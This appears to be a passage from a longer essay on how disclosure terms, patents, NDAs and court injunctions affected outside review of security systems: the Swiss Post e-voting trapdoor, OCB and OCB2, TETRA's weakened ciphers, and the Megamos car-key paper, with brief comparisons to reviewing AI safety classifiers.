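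### The researchers who did not sign

Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague reported the flaw on 12 March 2019 in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*. Lewis ran the Open Privacy Research Society, a Canadian non-profit, and Pereira and Teague were academic cryptographers. They had downloaded the code from an unofficial repository. To make sure it was genuine, they asked researchers with access to the official version, so their review depended partly on people who had registered.

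Open Privacy's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System* explains that working from a leaked copy let the team publish without the risk of being silenced. The team still contacted the Federal Chancellery and Swiss Post, agreed with them when each side would make its announcements, and accepted a short delay to allow for a response. It had not signed the agreement that would have let the owners decide how long the delay lasted, but Swiss Post later paid a reward for the discovery, and Open Privacy's share was 2,500 francs.

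### How the trapdoor worked

The flaw was in the part of the system that keeps votes secret. Before the servers decrypt the votes, four of them in turn shuffle and re-encrypt the whole batch, so that nobody can link a decrypted vote to a voter. Someone who controlled a server could use this step to replace votes. Each server therefore has to prove that the votes it passed on are the same ones it received, without revealing how it shuffled them.

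At the start of this proof, the server commits to the order of the shuffle without revealing it, and it must not be able to change that order later. In a simplified version, the server commits to a secret number *a* by choosing a random number *r* and publishing H^*r* × G^*a*, where H and G are large public numbers, using a kind of arithmetic that makes exponents very hard to work out. If nobody knows how G relates to H, the server can't find a different pair of numbers that gives the same result.

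Suppose the server secretly knows that G = H³. If it commits to *a* = 5 with *r* = 2, it publishes H² × H¹⁵, which equals H¹⁷. It can later claim that it committed to *a* = 1 with *r* = 14, and the claim will pass any check because H¹⁴ × H³ is also H¹⁷. The exponent 3 is a trapdoor, a secret value that lets its owner break a scheme that is secure against everyone else.

In Scytl's code, each server generated its own version of G by choosing a random exponent and raising a public number to that power. The exponent was the trapdoor, so security depended on the server erasing it from memory, and nobody else could check that it had.

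Lewis and colleagues demonstrated the fraud with a batch of four votes. Two were for one candidate, one was for a second, and the attacker did not know the fourth. A cheating server replaced one of the first candidate's votes with a copy of the second candidate's vote, which changed the winner. The server's false proof passed the official check. Because it looked the same as an honest proof, no later audit could have exposed the fraud.

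In this version of the attack, an attacker would have needed both the trapdoor and the random numbers that some voters' computers had used to encrypt their votes, which malware could have stolen. Another version required no information from voters, but it worked only if somebody had chosen the election's mathematical settings in a particular way. Swiss Post added that the attacker would have needed control of its secured computers and help from several insiders. That made fraud unlikely, but the claim of universal verifiability still did not hold, because universal verifiability was supposed to protect the result even if insiders cheated.

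The researchers saw no evidence that anyone had planted the trapdoor. They also did not believe the reasoning was wrong in Scytl's published formal proof that the system was secure. The proof assumed that the shuffle was sound and did not cover how the code generated these values.

Lewis's team soon found a second flaw, in the proofs that the servers had decrypted the votes correctly. In such a proof, the computer has to answer an unpredictable challenge, which it calculates from the statement it is proving. Scytl's formula for the challenge left out part of the statement. Someone controlling a server could therefore calculate the challenge first and then choose a false statement to fit it, which let them turn valid votes into nonsense, such as those for a candidate they disliked. The same mistake caused a third flaw, which allowed the voter's computer to send a meaningless vote while the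 voter saw all the right codes.

### Who else found the flaw

Lewis and colleagues acknowledged that Thomas Haines of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and Rolf Haenni of the Bern University of Applied Sciences had also discovered the trapdoor independently. Haines was later first author of a joint paper with Lewis's team, in which they say they did not enrol in Swiss Post's programme. Haenni presented his report as a contribution to Swiss Post's public intrusion test, an invitation to hackers that ran at the same time. He therefore probably used an official channel, but this does not show whether he had signed the agreement for the source code.

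He may not have needed the code. *Vulnerabilities discovered in Swiss Post's e-voting system*, an article in his university's online magazine, SocietyByte, says the serious flaws were already visible in the specification, which describes how the system should work. A good cryptographer could find them without running any software.

The agreement therefore did not stop people from finding the flaw or end all useful work through the official channel, where Swiss Post had received 84 comments on the code by the end of March. But at least one team, Lewis's, found the flaw only because it could get a leaked copy of the code without signing. Otherwise it would have had to accept the terms or give up. Under those terms, a flaw reported on the first day, 7 February, could not have become public before 24 March unless the owners agreed.

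Swiss Post admitted that somebody had identified the error in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Swiss Post had an interest in blaming its supplier, but the admission is probably reliable because it also embarrassed Swiss Post. Scytl later said that the code for generating the values safely was already in the software. Haines and colleagues replied that the software was not using it, and that as far as they knew none of the official audits had noticed. The flaw had remained for about two years while it was known only privately, and publication led to a promised correction almost at once.

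Publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will check it, though. Haines and colleagues looked at other vote-shuffling software and found the same mistake in several openly available research prototypes. The Swiss system attracted far more attention because it was about to run national votes and Swiss Post was offering rewards.

### Hacking the system and reading the code

About 3,200 people from 137 countries took part in the public intrusion test, which ran from 25 February to 24 March 2019. They could attack a running copy of the voting system over the internet, while others studied the code and documents. The figures in the table come from Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019).

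| | Intrusion test | Source code review |
|---|---|---|
| Findings submitted | 173 | 84 by the end of March |
| Confirmed or accepted | 16 (9%) | 28 (33%) |
| Critical | 0 | 3 |

Nobody broke into the ballot box during the intrusion test, and all 16 confirmed findings fell into the lowest category, "Best Practice". People who studied how the system worked found all three critical errors. Someone who saw only the intrusion test results would have thought the system was in good condition.

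An intrusion test measures how well a system keeps outsiders away from its servers. The trapdoor would have helped somebody who already controlled a server, so no number of failed break-ins could have revealed it. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*, the organisers also prohibited some attacks that represented real risks, because they considered other methods better for controlling those risks.

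A developer who lets outsiders attack a safety classifier only through a chatbot is running something like the intrusion test. The outsiders cannot check how the developer trained the classifier.

### What happened in Switzerland and New South Wales

On the day the trapdoor became public, the Swiss Federal Chancellery announced in *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) that the system did not meet the legal requirements. It told Swiss Post to improve its security processes and to "review and adapt the conditions for accessing the source code". The Chancellery evidently thought the terms needed to change, but it did not say which ones.

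Swissinfo's *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system* reports that the second flaw could have made votes invalid without the mathematical evidence revealing it. The third flaw led Swiss Post to withdraw both systems from the votes of 19 May, because it also existed in the older one, which four cantons had used since 2016. Swiss Post ruled out past manipulation, reasoning that this flaw produced invalid votes, which would have shown up when the servers decrypted the ballot box. Haines and colleagues agreed that such votes would probably have alerted somebody, but said the formal check would still have passed.

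Swiss Post also did not offer its system for the federal elections in October. In June the Swiss government postponed its plan to make electronic voting a regular option, citing the flaws. The Chancellery commissioned three expert reports on the older system.

The discovery also affected Australia, where New South Wales was in the middle of a state election when the Swiss report appeared. The state's iVote system used Scytl software, and Pursuit (2019), a University of Melbourne magazine, reports that it contained the trapdoor too. The state's electoral commission installed an emergency fix during the election, before it decrypted the votes. When Lewis's team published the second Swiss flaw 12 days after the first, the commission denied that it affected iVote, and outsiders could not check because the code was secret. The state has since opened the code to review.

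A 45-day silence starting on 12 March would have lasted until 26 April, weeks after New South Wales counted its votes. Scytl supplied both the Swiss and New South Wales systems, so it could still have warned the state privately. But the state's voters would have depended on Scytl, which had left the same error in its Swiss software since 2017.

### The programme from 2021

In spring 2020 Swiss Post acquired from Scytl the rights it needed to develop the software on its own, according to Cortier, Debant and Gaudry. It then changed the code and the terms. Swiss Post's *Publications and source code* says that the company published all the core security components in 2021 and began an open-ended bug bounty, which offers rewards for finding flaws. Swiss Post's *Community programme* says that feedback from the participants in 2019 helped shape the new arrangements, especially how outsiders could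 work with the company.

Swiss Post released some components under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, including the library of cryptographic algorithms described in its *Disclosure of e-voting system*. The library includes the algorithms for shuffling votes, where the trapdoor had been. The company later also open-sourced the verification software that cantons use to check the proofs. Companies and foreign election authorities can therefore examine, reuse and improve the parts on which the safety claim most depends. The rest of the system remains under more restrictive terms, but anyone can download it from a public repository and run a complete simulated election on their own computer.

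Swiss Post's bounty rules include a legal safe harbour like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed for AI companies. Testing that follows the rules counts as authorised access under Swiss criminal law. If a third party takes legal action against a tester who followed the rules, Swiss Post will tell the authorities that the tester complied. It also promises not to file a complaint over broken rules unless somebody uses the material commercially or "productively", which presumably means to run real votes.

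| | 2019 agreement | Programme from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may get the code | Registered private individuals | Anyone |
| Commercial use | Prohibited | Allowed for the open-source components |
| Publishing a flaw | 45 days after the last exchange, or longer if the owners chose | Coordinated with Swiss Post under a code of conduct |
| Publication by Swiss Post | Details of code findings for registered users | All accepted findings, with credit to the finder |
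| Consequence of breaking the rules | Loss of access and possible legal liability | Exclusion from the programme; a complaint only over commercial or productive use |

Under the safe harbour, Swiss Post can still protect its revenue by acting against a competitor that sells its voting system, but a researcher who publishes too early risks losing a reward and a place in the programme rather than a lawsuit from Swiss Post. A developer of a safety classifier could make the same promise to researchers without giving up any licence fees, but it should define "commercially" more precisely so that the exception for commercial use does not cover paid consultants.

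Swiss Post also offers much larger rewards than the sum Open Privacy received. By March 2026 it was offering between €70,000 and €230,000 for a way to manipulate votes without voters or the system detecting it. It offered up to €50,000 for breaking the secrecy of a vote on the server or finding another critical flaw in the code. The attack has to respect the system's stated assumptions, so one that requires all four groups of servers to be dishonest does not qualify. The 2019 trapdoor worked with a single dishonest server and would probably have qualified for the highest category.

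### What reviewers have found since

Outsiders had submitted 396 reports to the bounty programme by March 2026, including some that Swiss Post rejected. The total doesn't show how severe the flaws were, but the average payment of about €2,087 suggests that most of the rewarded flaws were minor. At least one was serious, because the highest payment was €40,000. An ordinary high-severity flaw earned at most €30,000 on the scale in force in 2026, and rates were lower before Swiss Post raised them in 2024.

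Cortier and colleagues found one serious problem before the new system went into use. Dishonest authorities could choose several voters and learn how they had voted without being noticed, even if as many authorities were honest as the design required. The attack threatened the secrecy of votes, unlike the 2019 trapdoor, which had threatened the count. The researchers also said that Swiss Post had fixed the 2019 flaws and greatly improved the structure of the code and documents.

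The Federal Chancellery also pays independent experts to examine the system and publishes their reports. BFH, the Bern University of Applied Sciences, described the first results as mixed. One team found the documents much better than in 2020 but still narrower than the ordinance required. While answering that team's questions, Swiss Post realised that individual verifiability failed again, this time because the system did not properly authenticate some of its data.

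Haenni, one of those who had found the trapdoor, became a paid examiner. *Examination of the Swiss Post Internet Voting System* (Haenni, Koenig and Locher, 2024) covers the versions released that February and March. The three had been reporting to the Chancellery since March 2022. Bounties reward people for finding flaws but not for spending weeks on code that turns out to be sound. Paying an expert to examine each new version addresses that weakness. Because the regulator pays, the examiners don't depend on Swiss Post for their fee.

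Intrusion tests have continued to produce reassuring results, but failed attacks are weak evidence that the design is sound. As in 2019, people who studied the design found the most serious problems that have become public. Swiss Post counted almost 70,000 attacks by 3,400 hackers over four weeks in 2022, none of them successful. Swiss Post's *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test* (2024) records that the voting server was improved after a hacker's report. The hacker received 1,500 francs, close to the programme's maximum for a low-severity flaw, plus a 3,000-franc bonus for the first confirmed finding. A further test ended in August 2025.

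### Why the terms cannot take all the credit

The system was broken in 2019 under restrictive terms and improved under better ones, but too much else changed at the same time to tell how much the terms mattered. Swiss Post took over the development from Scytl and rewrote much of the software. The better code had fewer flaws, and clearer documents made the remaining ones easier to find. The rewards grew, and the Chancellery began to pay for repeated examinations. Reviewers also knew from the 2019 discoveries which kinds of mistake to look for.

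The 2019 review was also less restricted than the agreement suggests, because the leaked copies gave people who refused the terms much the same access as those who accepted them. Comparing the two periods therefore partly compares two kinds of open review. Measuring how much the agreement alone would have hindered review would require a similar system whose code had not leaked. The closest case is iVote, which contained the same trapdoor but kept its code secret. Nobody outside had reported the flaw in iVote until the Swiss code became available. That comparison supports disclosure over secrecy, but it does not show how much the wording of a licence matters.

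The evidence against the publication terms is stronger because it does not depend on comparing the two programmes. At least one capable team refused to sign them, and the 45-day delay would have kept a flaw from the public during a real election. The ban on commercial use played a smaller part. Open Privacy objected to the risk of being silenced and did not mention the ban.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

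Apple has published code under a limited licence to support a privacy claim about Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a user's iPhone or Mac. Apple says its servers use the user's data only to answer the request and that nobody, including Apple staff, can read it.

In June 2024 Apple promised to publish the software for every version of these servers, in the form the machines run. Before a user's device sends a request, it checks that the server's software matches an entry in a public log. Apple could not give reviewers one program and run another without defeating that check. Publishing source code alone does not solve this problem. Swiss voters who trusted the published code also had to trust that Swiss Post was running it.

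Four months later Apple released the source code of a few important components, including the software that checks a server's identity and a program that filters private data out of server logs. Apple said its "limited-use license" allowed deeper analysis of the service. To study the rest, researchers have to work backwards from the finished programs, which takes much longer than reading source code. Apple also provided tools for running the server software on a Mac, and offered rewards from $50,000 to $1 million for flaws that exposed users' data.

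Apple had already given auditors and selected researchers early access, but its announcement included none of their findings. The large rewards gave outsiders a good reason to look, but they don't show what anyone found. The tools run the server software with demonstration AI models, so they help reviewers test whether the service protects a user's request but not whether Apple's own model answers it safely.

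## One encryption scheme patented, another kept secret

Long before Swiss Post published its code, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) that a military cipher should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. The key is a short secret, such as a string of 128 ones and zeros, that the sender and receiver share. An army can replace a lost key the same day, but replacing a cipher may require replacing every machine that uses it.

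The principle does not oblige anyone to publish a design, but cryptographers want designs published because a weak cipher's output can look just as random as a strong one's. The main way to find a weakness is for skilled people to look for one, and designers who fail to break their own cipher may have missed something. When the US standards agency NIST needed a new national cipher in 1997, it invited designs from anyone and let the world's cryptographers attack the 15 candidates. It announced its choice, now called AES, in October 2000.

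The principle applies less well to a safety classifier because it has no key, so nothing remains secret once attackers have its weights. The classifier's developer therefore has a better reason than a cipher's designer to choose who examines it.

### What OCB does

OCB is a method for encrypting a message and detecting any tampering with it. Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, designed it with three colleagues, building on work by Charanjit Jutla of IBM. OCB uses a block cipher, usually AES, which scrambles a message in 128-bit blocks.

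Before Jutla's work, software usually made one pass over a message to encrypt it and another to compute a code that would reveal tampering, so a message of 100 blocks took about 200 uses of the block cipher. The first version of OCB took 102. Rogaway (2023) says in *OCB*, a question-and-answer page, that the current version is usually two to six times as fast as CCM and GCM, the main alternatives.

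Rogaway's team published the whole design of the OCB encryption scheme at a conference in 2001, with a proof of its security, and gave away code. Rogaway had also applied for patents in October 2000 and February 2001. So anyone could study OCB, but companies needed a licence to use it in their products.

### Twenty years of licences

Rogaway changed the terms several times, and each change made OCB cheaper or free for more people.

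| Date | Free of charge | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | Non-commercial use; developers of free software could request a licence | $100,000 for Wi-Fi products, or $200,000 for any product except software toolkits |
| March 2005 | Non-commercial use outside government; software under the GNU General Public License | $70,000 |
| January 2013 | Open-source software, other non-military software, and the OpenSSL encryption library | A small fee for other uses |
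| By February 2021 | All uses | None |

Every fee was a single payment with no royalties. Rogaway (2002) promised in his offer that the terms would always be "simple, fair, and public". In *OCB*, the letter containing the next offer, Rogaway (2005) pointed out that he held only US patents, so companies that made and sold products elsewhere did not need his permission. The 2005 terms treated government use separately from non-commercial use, which made clear that a government institute would have had to pay. The notice in the invented classifier example leaves this unclear.

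*License for Non-Military Software Implementations of OCB* (Rogaway, 2013) let companies use OCB in closed-source products without paying, provided the software was not military. Rogaway later explained in *OCB is Free* that he had wanted to keep his work out of military projects while leaving "a small space" where he would feel comfortable charging. The open-source and non-military licences also ended if the user sued someone else for using OCB.

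The military condition was hard to interpret. Gutmann (2021), in *AES GCM insecure vs OCB1/OCB3*, asked whether a developer would break it if a stranger downloaded the software and used it on a defence contract. He also asked about card payments at a shop on a military base. A supplier with thousands of customers could not easily find out how they all used the software, and Rogaway would have found the condition just as hard to enforce. The behavioural-use clauses in AI licences raise the same problem.

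### The effect on adoption

Rogaway writes in *OCB is Free* that the licensing approach "proved to be ineffective". He does not say whether he means that it failed to earn money, keep out the military or spread OCB. In an early, undated version of his question-and-answer page, *OCB*, he wrote that at least one party had bought a licence but gave no details, so the income from the patents is unknown.

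There is better evidence that the patents limited adoption. When the early page predicted that standards bodies would eventually adopt OCB widely, OCB was in a draft of the Wi-Fi standard. Rogaway writes in his lecture slides, *The Evolution of Authenticated Encryption*, that "politics and patent-avoidance" then led three other cryptographers to develop CCM. The Wi-Fi standard adopted CCM, and NIST followed. According to *OCB*, NIST officials had been reluctant to standardise any patented method of this kind. Engineers therefore accepted CCM, which was slower, to avoid needing permission to use OCB.

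The price of the licence was probably not the main obstacle, because $100,000 is a small sum for a company that sells millions of Wi-Fi devices. Both ends of an encrypted connection have to use the same method. Gutmann (2014), in *Licensing OCB (RFC 7253)*, pointed out that a licence is of little use to a maker of web server software unless every other maker has one too. A company can use a safety classifier to protect its own chatbot whatever its rivals do, so a fee should reduce the adoption of a classifier less than it reduced the adoption of OCB.

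A company that paid Rogaway for a license might still have faced a claim from another patent holder. IBM held patents on Jutla's work, and the company VDG held one on a related scheme. Rogaway wrote that he never knew whether those patents covered OCB. The low adoption therefore cannot all be due to his licensing terms.

The licensing limits still caused trouble after most software could use OCB for free. In *ISE seeks help with some crypto drafts*, a 2019 discussion among people who write internet standards, one participant recalled asking to use OCB in IPsec, which protects traffic between networks, and learning that an earlier licence covered only TLS, which protects web traffic. The terms had since loosened, but he still objected to specifying a method that not everyone could use.

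By then Rogaway had decided to let the patents lapse by not paying the renewal fees. Callas (2021), in *AES GCM insecure vs OCB1/OCB3*, reported learning this from the patent office's records and asking Rogaway whether it was intentional. The question mattered because a US patent owner who misses a payment by mistake can ask to have the patent restored. In a public message, *OCB patents are abandoned; freely usable* (2021), Rogaway confirmed that he had abandoned all the OCB patents and put his rights in the public domain. The patents would have expired at about that time anyway, since US patents generally last 20 years from filing.

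A day or so after the announcement, Werner (2021), in *OCB statement from Rogaway*, suggested that OpenPGP, a major standard for encrypting email and files, could now require all software to support OCB. The revised standard of 2024 did so, about 23 years after OCB was published. By then, nobody needed Rogaway's licence any more.

### The flaw in OCB2

In 2004, Rogaway published OCB2, the second of three versions of OCB, mainly so that OCB could also protect unencrypted information such as a message's address. The international standards body ISO adopted it in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 30 October 2018) showed that an attacker who had seen only one encrypted message, with mostly known contents, could forge messages that the receiver would accept as genuine.

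Rogaway's proof had seemed to rule this out by showing that anyone who could break OCB2 could also break the block cipher inside it, such as AES, which nobody has a practical way to break. In an early page of questions and answers about the first version of OCB, he acknowledged that a proof could contain a major bug but called the possibility "very remote". He also argued that proofs had made it largely unnecessary to wait years while outsiders attacked a method like OCB. OCB2 came with the same sort of assurance as the first version, which has no known flaw of this kind.

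The mistake concerned the secret masks that OCB2 combines with each block. Let M be a block of the message, E the block cipher and Δ the mask for that block's position. The symbol ⊕ stands for a way of adding strings of bits in which adding the same string twice cancels it out. For most blocks, OCB2 adds the mask both before and after using the cipher:

Δ ⊕ E(M ⊕ Δ)

For the last block it leaves out the second addition, which saves a step:

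E(M ⊕ Δ)

Either formula is safe by itself, but anyone who sees the results of both for the same input and mask can work out the mask, because it is the difference between them. In ordinary arithmetic, if one formula gives 47 and the other 40, the mask must be 7. Rogaway's proof therefore assumed that nobody could make OCB2 use both formulas with the same mask.

*An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption* (Minematsu, 2018) explained how an attacker could violate that assumption. The attacker can turn a block from the middle of a genuine message into the last block of a shorter, forged one. The sender used the longer formula at that position, but the receiver uses the shorter one. The proof was right about the masks but did not show that OCB2 always obeyed the rule when a receiver handled a forgery. A repair needs only one more addition per message, but the repaired version is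 incompatible with the old one.

Inoue and Minematsu had said that their attacks did not reveal the contents of messages, but within about two and a half weeks Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata found ways to do that too. In January 2019 the ISO group responsible for the standard told people to stop using OCB2. *OCB* now labels OCB2 "Buggy!" but still argues that confidence in such methods should come from proofs, not from the failure of attacks. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying" because OCB2 had had both a proof and an international standard behind it.

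### Whether the patents delayed the discovery

OCB2 had been public for 14 years when its flaw was discovered. Most open-source encryption libraries had left it out, probably because of the patents. The patents may have delayed the discovery, since fewer products meant fewer engineers with a reason to examine OCB2, but this is conjecture because nobody has measured how much attention it would have received without them.

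The available evidence mostly suggests that the patents did not stop academics from studying OCB. Minematsu lists six earlier outside analyses of the OCB family, published between 2002 and 2017, though some concerned other versions or deliberate misuse. Experts did examine OCB2 but missed its flaw: one of the analyses, by Kazumaro Aoki and Kan Yasuda, offered a new security argument that covered OCB2 and was wrong about it.

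More engineers might not have helped either. An engineer who adds OCB2 to a product checks that the code follows the specification, but the flaw was in the specification itself. Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu discovered it by reading the proof, which they were studying for educational purposes and to look for possible improvements. They noticed a small gap and first tried to repair it, because they believed OCB2 was secure.

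GCM is a rough comparison because it had no patent problem and became far more widely used. Its designers published it in 2004, the same year as OCB2, and its proof also contained a mistake, which Iwata, Minematsu and a colleague reported in 2012. GCM remained secure, but with a weaker guarantee. The mistake took eight years to be reported, compared with 14 for OCB2, as one would expect if wider use attracts more scrutiny, but two cases with the same researcher involved in both are very little evidence.

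Inoue and Minematsu worked for NEC, a Japanese electronics company. They could study the design, test their attack on freely available code and publish the result without asking Rogaway. A notice that permitted only academic review might have made NEC's lawyers hesitate. Minematsu concluded that the quality of proofs matters but that active checking by third parties matters even more. Rogaway's terms allowed that checking, though it took a long time.

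### TETRA's secret ciphers

TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) is a radio standard that police forces, emergency services and some armed forces use in more than 100 countries. Operators of railways, ports and power grids use it too, sometimes to send commands to equipment. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) first published the standard in 1995 but left out the ciphers. Manufacturers could get those only by signing a non-disclosure agreement.

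The original standard had four ciphers. European police and emergency services used TEA2, and their counterparts elsewhere could often get TEA3. TEA1 was for commercial users and for export to countries that were not allowed the stronger ciphers, and TEA4 was hardly used. Customers could look up the official key length of 80 bits, but the designs were secret.

Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels of Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, recovered the ciphers without ETSI's help. They bought a Motorola radio, got past the protections on its chip and worked out the algorithms from its contents. Like the team that studied Swiss Post's leaked code, they had signed nothing that would stop them from publishing.

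On 24 July 2023 they announced five vulnerabilities, and *All Cops Are Broadcasting*, a paper for a security conference that August, gave the details. The most striking was in TEA1, a cipher that reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. An eavesdropper could find the reduced key within minutes on consumer hardware. A computer that took one minute to try all of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit keys would need about 535 million years to try every 80-bit key.

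Another serious flaw in how radios and base stations kept their encryption synchronised affected networks whichever cipher they used. The researchers found no comparable shortcut in TEA2.

TEA1's weakness had therefore gone without a public technical report for about 28 years. Some people knew of it during that time, but the customers who relied on the cipher were the least likely to know. Any manufacturer that built TEA1 into a radio had a description of the step that shortened the key. The journalist Kim Zetter, who reported the findings for Wired, also pointed to a leaked 2006 US diplomatic cable that described exported TETRA equipment as having a key of less than 40 bits.

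### ETSI's defence and its change of policy

Midnight Blue called the shortened key a backdoor. ETSI rejected the word, replying that national security agencies had helped specify TETRA's security and that export controls determined how strong the encryption could be. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the responsible committee, argued that a key of that length had seemed adequate in the 1990s and that keeping a design secret could help protect it.

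Export law plausibly explains why the cipher was weak. Governments restricted the sale of strong encryption in the 1990s, and a manufacturer that ignored the rules could not have exported its radios. But the rules do not explain why customers saw a figure of 80 bits when the real strength was 32. Secrecy prevented customers from allowing for the weakness. A port operator who knew about it could have added another layer of encryption or kept sensitive commands off the radio.

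ETSI and TCCA, the industry's trade association, also said that they knew of no attacks on working networks. This is weak reassurance, because someone who records radio signals and decrypts them leaves no trace. Their stronger point was that ETSI had already been revising the standard and had released new ciphers in 2022.

Secrecy probably kept out some attackers. Midnight Blue needed specialised skills and many months to extract the algorithms, which would have been beyond most criminals but not a well-funded intelligence agency. Publication removed that obstacle while many networks were still using TEA1. The researchers tried to limit the harm by informing the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre in December 2021 and waiting about a year and a half before going public. That is far longer than the 90 days software researchers commonly allow, but organisations can take years to update or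 replace thousands of radios.

In November 2023 ETSI announced that its committee had agreed unanimously to publish all the TETRA radio ciphers. The decision mattered more for the replacements released in 2022, which ETSI had also kept secret, than for the original ciphers, which Midnight Blue had already made public. Academic cryptographers have since begun to study the ciphers, for example in *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3*.

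### The 2025 findings

ETSI's decision covered the encryption between a radio and the network. Some police and military users add end-to-end encryption, which is supposed to protect a conversation even from someone who controls the network. After the 2023 disclosure, end-to-end encryption was an obvious precaution for users worried about TEA1, but its design was also available only under an NDA.

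In August 2025 the same three researchers reported extracting one version of it from a radio made by Sepura. That version used AES with a 128-bit key, but one variant reduced the key's effective strength to 56 bits. At the rate in the earlier example, one computer would need about 32 years to try every 56-bit key, and a thousand computers would need less than two weeks. The researchers also found that an attacker could insert or replay messages, and that ETSI's earlier fix for the synchronisation flaw did not work.

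ETSI replied that the end-to-end system was not part of its standard. A group within TCCA had designed it, and customers could choose other products. That is a fair answer about responsibility, but it does not help customers who chose the weakened variant without knowing it was weakened, and Midnight Blue doubted that all the buyers had known. The cipher was AES, one of the most thoroughly tested in the world, but public scrutiny of AES could not protect users from a secret step that weakened its key.

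### A fee compared with an NDA

The flaw in OCB2 lasted 14 years and the one in TEA1 lasted 28, but the two cases are less similar than those figures make them seem. Although several experts had examined Rogaway's proof, nobody is known to have noticed the gap in it before 2018. The shortened key in TEA1 was deliberate, and a competent cryptographer with the specification would probably have spotted it quickly. Publication could therefore have exposed TEA1's weakness in the 1990s, but OCB2 shows that publication does not guarantee that anyone will find a subtle mistake.

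Anyone could test Inoue and Minematsu's claim against public code, and within weeks Poettering and Iwata had made the attack much more severe. TETRA's users had to wait two years, until Midnight Blue took apart another radio, to learn about the weakness in the end-to-end encryption. Outsiders who want to study a secret design have to extract it again from each new product, and they may face legal threats, as the researchers who broke the Megamos car-key cipher did.

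Rogaway's patents and ETSI's NDA also harmed different people. The patents kept OCB out of products, so users got slower encryption, but they could still choose a method that outsiders had examined. TETRA spread widely, and its users could not tell that some of them had bought much weaker protection than others. A developer who charges companies to use a safety classifier but lets anyone test it would cause the same kind of harm as Rogaway's patents. But the harm could be much greater than it was for OCB if the fee leads a rival to leave its chatbot unprotected instead of using a slower substitute.

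## Papers published late or with details removed

Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege broke the Megamos car-key cipher without having signed any agreement with its owners. An English court still blocked publication of their paper for two years, because Volkswagen argued that it would help car thieves. In 2011, a US advisory board asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on bird flu. Both restrictions were meant to prevent harm, and in both disputes the public learned that there was a danger but could not see all the evidence for it.

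### The injunction against the Megamos paper

A Megamos Crypto chip in a car key identifies itself to the car by radio. If the car does not recognise the chip, the engine won't start. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015) reports that 26 makes of vehicle used the chip in at least some models. European rules had required such an immobiliser in every new car since 1995.

According to Communications of the ACM (2013), the French company Thales designed the cipher in those cars in the mid-1990s and licensed it to EM Microelectronic, a Swiss chip maker. EM sold chips to Delphi, which built complete immobilisers for Volkswagen and others. The researchers told EM about the flaws in November 2012 and planned to publish in August 2013. Volkswagen heard of the paper only on 23 May 2013, and then sued. It could sue in England because Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham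 that February.

The researchers had found the secret cipher inside Tango Programmer, a €1,000 tool for making car keys that a Bulgarian company sold openly. An earlier English ruling had allowed buyers to take a product apart to learn its secrets. According to motorlaw's *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), the judge, Mr Justice Birss, thought that ruling did not help the researchers because the tool's origins were "murky" and they had done little to check them. If the Bulgarian company had misused a trade secret, publishing the cipher would be a breach of confidence.

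English courts are supposed to be "exceedingly slow" to stop a publication before trial unless the claimant will probably win, and the judge thought Volkswagen or Thales probably would. He recognised the value of academic free speech but weighed it against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". On 25 June 2013 he ordered the researchers to leave out the cipher. They withdrew the paper, and Verdult gave a talk at the August conference without the paper's technical core.

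Robert Carolina, a lawyer, and Kenneth Paterson, a cryptographer, criticised the ruling in an article that the legal blog barnoldlaw (2013) quotes at length. They pointed out that the court had accepted that others could get the cipher by reasonably accessible means. A laboratory could extract it from the chip for about €50,000, which an organised gang could presumably afford. But the judge's worry had some basis, because Verdult and Garcia (2015), in *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer*, note that Tango Programmer and similar tools contained the cipher but could not recover a key's secret code. The paper explained how to recover it, which would have saved a thief the hardest part of the work.

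### What the delay protected and what it cost

The order was based on a preliminary view of who would probably win, and it was supposed to last until a full trial. Instead, the two sides negotiated for more than a year, according to The Independent's *Car-hacking scandal*, and the paper came out in August 2015 after a two-year delay. The published version left out one sentence describing a component of the chip's calculations, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015).

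The delay was most useful against two of the paper's three attacks. Those relied on careless settings, such as predictable secret codes, which car makers could correct in new keys. By 2015 Verdult and Garcia understood that measures against both were in place, though they don't say how many keys already in use had received them. The third attack exploited the cipher's design, so only a new cipher could stop it. For cars already sold, a two-year delay could at most postpone that risk. An attacker needed to get close to both the car and its key, as a parking attendant might, which makes theft on the scale the judge feared less likely.

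Nobody seems to have measured how many thefts the injunction prevented, but its harms are easier to identify. Owners could have blocked one of the attacks by locking the memory of their keys with a suitable radio device. Few would have done this themselves, but locksmiths could have offered the service. Car buyers could not find out which models had the weak chip, although a better one would have added at most a dollar to the price of the car. Police had also told the researchers that some cars were disappearing and nobody could explain how. The owner of such a car might have had trouble convincing an insurer that it had been stolen.

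Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, objected that criminals would carry on as before while honest people would not know what was wrong. Motorlaw replied that it mattered more for Volkswagen and Thales to know, since they could fix the weakness. That answer puts a lot of trust in the companies, given that EM had known about the weakness since November 2012 and, according to Carolina and Paterson, the researchers had heard very little back.

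### Why a Dutch court allowed the Mifare paper

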